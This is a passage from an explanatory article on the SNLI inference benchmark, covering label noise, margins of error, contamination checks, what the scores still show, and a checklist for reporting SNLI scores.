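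The photo captions also limit what a score can show. Potts reports in the lecture slides *Natural Language Inference* that 74% of SNLI premises are full sentences. The data contain so few words for belief or possibility that even a perfect score would be little evidence of how a model handles "She thinks he may have left". All five models in the table of current scores scored 1 to 8 points lower on MultiNLI, which has more varied text.

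SNLI's labels are good, but not accurate enough for the scores that models now reach. A test with 4% wrong labels can easily separate a system that scores 78% from one that scores 88%. But a model that scores 94.7% disagrees with the labels on only about 530 of 10,000 pairs, and wrong labels could account for most of them.

A test set of 10,000 pairs is large enough to detect differences of about a point. At a score of 92%, the standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 10,000), or 0.27 points, so the 95% margin of error is about half a point either way. Comparing two models on the same pairs is more precise, because only the pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong matter. If there are 500 such pairs, chance alone typically produces a difference of √500, or 22 pairs, so a gap of about 44 pairs, or 0.44 points, would be significant. Three successive records on the Stanford list, 91.9%,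 92.1% and 92.3%, differ by less than that.

SNLI also does little to meet the fourth requirement. Potts notes that some of its sentences reflect stereotypes, and the scoring doesn't penalize models for relying on them. RoBERTa's score drops 10 points on the stricter labels in *Similarity between Units of Natural Language*, which suggests that a model can gain points on SNLI by reproducing the assumptions of the people who wrote its sentences, though the drop also reflects factors other than bias.

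### Contamination

SNLI's test pairs and their labels have been online since 2015, so a language model may have been trained on them. Madaan and colleagues looked for eight-token sequences that appeared in both the test examples and the text they used for training. They then compared a model's accuracy on the full test with its accuracy on the examples with little overlap, and found almost no difference for SNLI and MultiNLI.

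They ran this check on two models they had trained, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The smaller model scored no better than chance on SNLI, so it had no inflated score to detect, and the finding depends on the larger one. Much of the overlap came from premises, which were public before SNLI existed and don't reveal the labels.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* found a similar pattern for MultiNLI. The training text of OLMo 2, an earlier model in the OLMo series, contained matches for 21% of the premises but only 1% to 4% of the longer hypotheses. The researchers then tested whether four models kept more of their accuracy on damaged text when they had probably seen the premise. Only 7 of 80 comparisons, which also covered ANLI, showed a reliable difference, and chance alone would produce about four. In some of the 7, the models kept more of their accuracy when they had probably seen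 the premise, and in others they kept less.

Both checks look for exact matches, so they would miss paraphrased copies. A model can also learn SNLI's one-photo rule and its writers' habits from the public training pairs, even if its training data contains no test pairs. Its score "without examples" would then be closer to a fine-tuned score. Such training might explain why OLMo 3 7B scores 88.8% on MultiNLI from a bare instruction, while Llama 3.1 8B reaches only 68.9% with its best prompt. OLMo 3 and Qwen3.8 also showed the clearest signs of using clues in MultiNLI's hypotheses. Neither observation proves that they trained on such pairs.

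### What the scores are still good for

The best argument against SNLI is that a high score is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. ELECTRA-small scores 89%, yet a slang word at the end of a sentence can make it err. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* describes understanding as "sufficient for a high score but not necessary" on MultiNLI. Understanding may not even be sufficient, since Grok 4.7 got nearly all the clear new pairs right but only 71.8% of MultiNLI's. The strongest fine-tuned models score so close together that wrong labels could decide their ranking.

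Madaan and colleagues make the best case for keeping inference benchmarks. Larger models scored higher than smaller ones on SNLI in both model families they tested, so the scores can reflect real differences between models. They also measured whether scores rise steadily during training, using a rank correlation that is 1 if every checkpoint scores higher than the one before and about 0 if there is no trend. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the correlation was 0.64 on SNLI and 0.77 on MultiNLI. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it was only 0.05 on SNLI and 0.34 on MultiNLI, so SNLI is little use for tracking a small model's progress early in training.

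Inference data are also useful for studying disagreement. Madaan and colleagues read 40 of Llama 3.1 405B's errors on MultiNLI and found some room for interpretation in every one. In one example, the premise is "Sorry but that's how it is", and the hypothesis says that this is how things are, with no apologies. Of 100 people, 48 chose entailment, 40 contradiction and 12 neutral. On ChaosNLI's SNLI pairs, Llama 3.1 405B matched the original label 64.6% of the time and the majority label from 100 people 67.3% of the time. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also uses ChaosNLI to study seven models that reason before answering.

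Both sides have a point, because a test can rank models correctly without measuring how well they understand language. If clues raise every model's score by a similar amount, a much better model will still score higher. The comparison becomes unreliable when models are close in ability or differ in how much they have learned about the dataset. It is also unreliable when scores are near the ceiling. For example, OLMo 3 7B and 32B are half a point apart on MultiNLI but 10 points apart on ANLI.

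SNLI is still a reasonable minimum check. If a model fine-tuned on half a million SNLI pairs scores 75%, something is wrong with the model or its training. A score of 93% shows that a model has learned to predict this dataset's labels, but other tests are needed to determine how much of that is inference.

### Reporting an SNLI score

Anyone who reports an SNLI score can make it much more informative with a few additions:

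1. Say whether the model trained on SNLI or similar data, as far as anyone knows, and whether the score comes from the development set or the test set. For a prompted model, give the exact prompt and average over several random sets of examples. Choose the prompt on the development set and use the test set only once.
2. Report how often the model predicts each label. If one label dominates, part of the error may come from a preference for that answer. When answer probabilities are available, *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* corrects for this by subtracting each answer's average score before choosing the highest.
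3. Give separate results for the Hard and Easy subsets, and include a strong hypothesis-only baseline. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports a baseline of 57.7%, but fastText reached 67.0% in 2018. A weak baseline makes the clues look less serious than they are.
4. Break accuracy down by whether the gold label received three, four or five votes. The votes are in the published files, so this costs almost nothing. A gain that appears only on three-vote pairs may just be better prediction of a noisy vote.
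5. Use a paired significance test, and don't rank models that are less than half a point apart. For gaps of around a point, read a sample of the pairs on which the models differ and check whose answers are actually right.
6. Don't describe 89.0% as human performance or call a higher score superhuman.
7. Add at least one test from another source. Kaushik and colleagues' revised premises, combined with the originals, test whether the model uses the premise, and MultiNLI covers other kinds of text. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* also recommends pairs written after the model's training data were collected.
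8. Publish the model's prediction for every pair, so that others can compare models directly and look for wrong labels.
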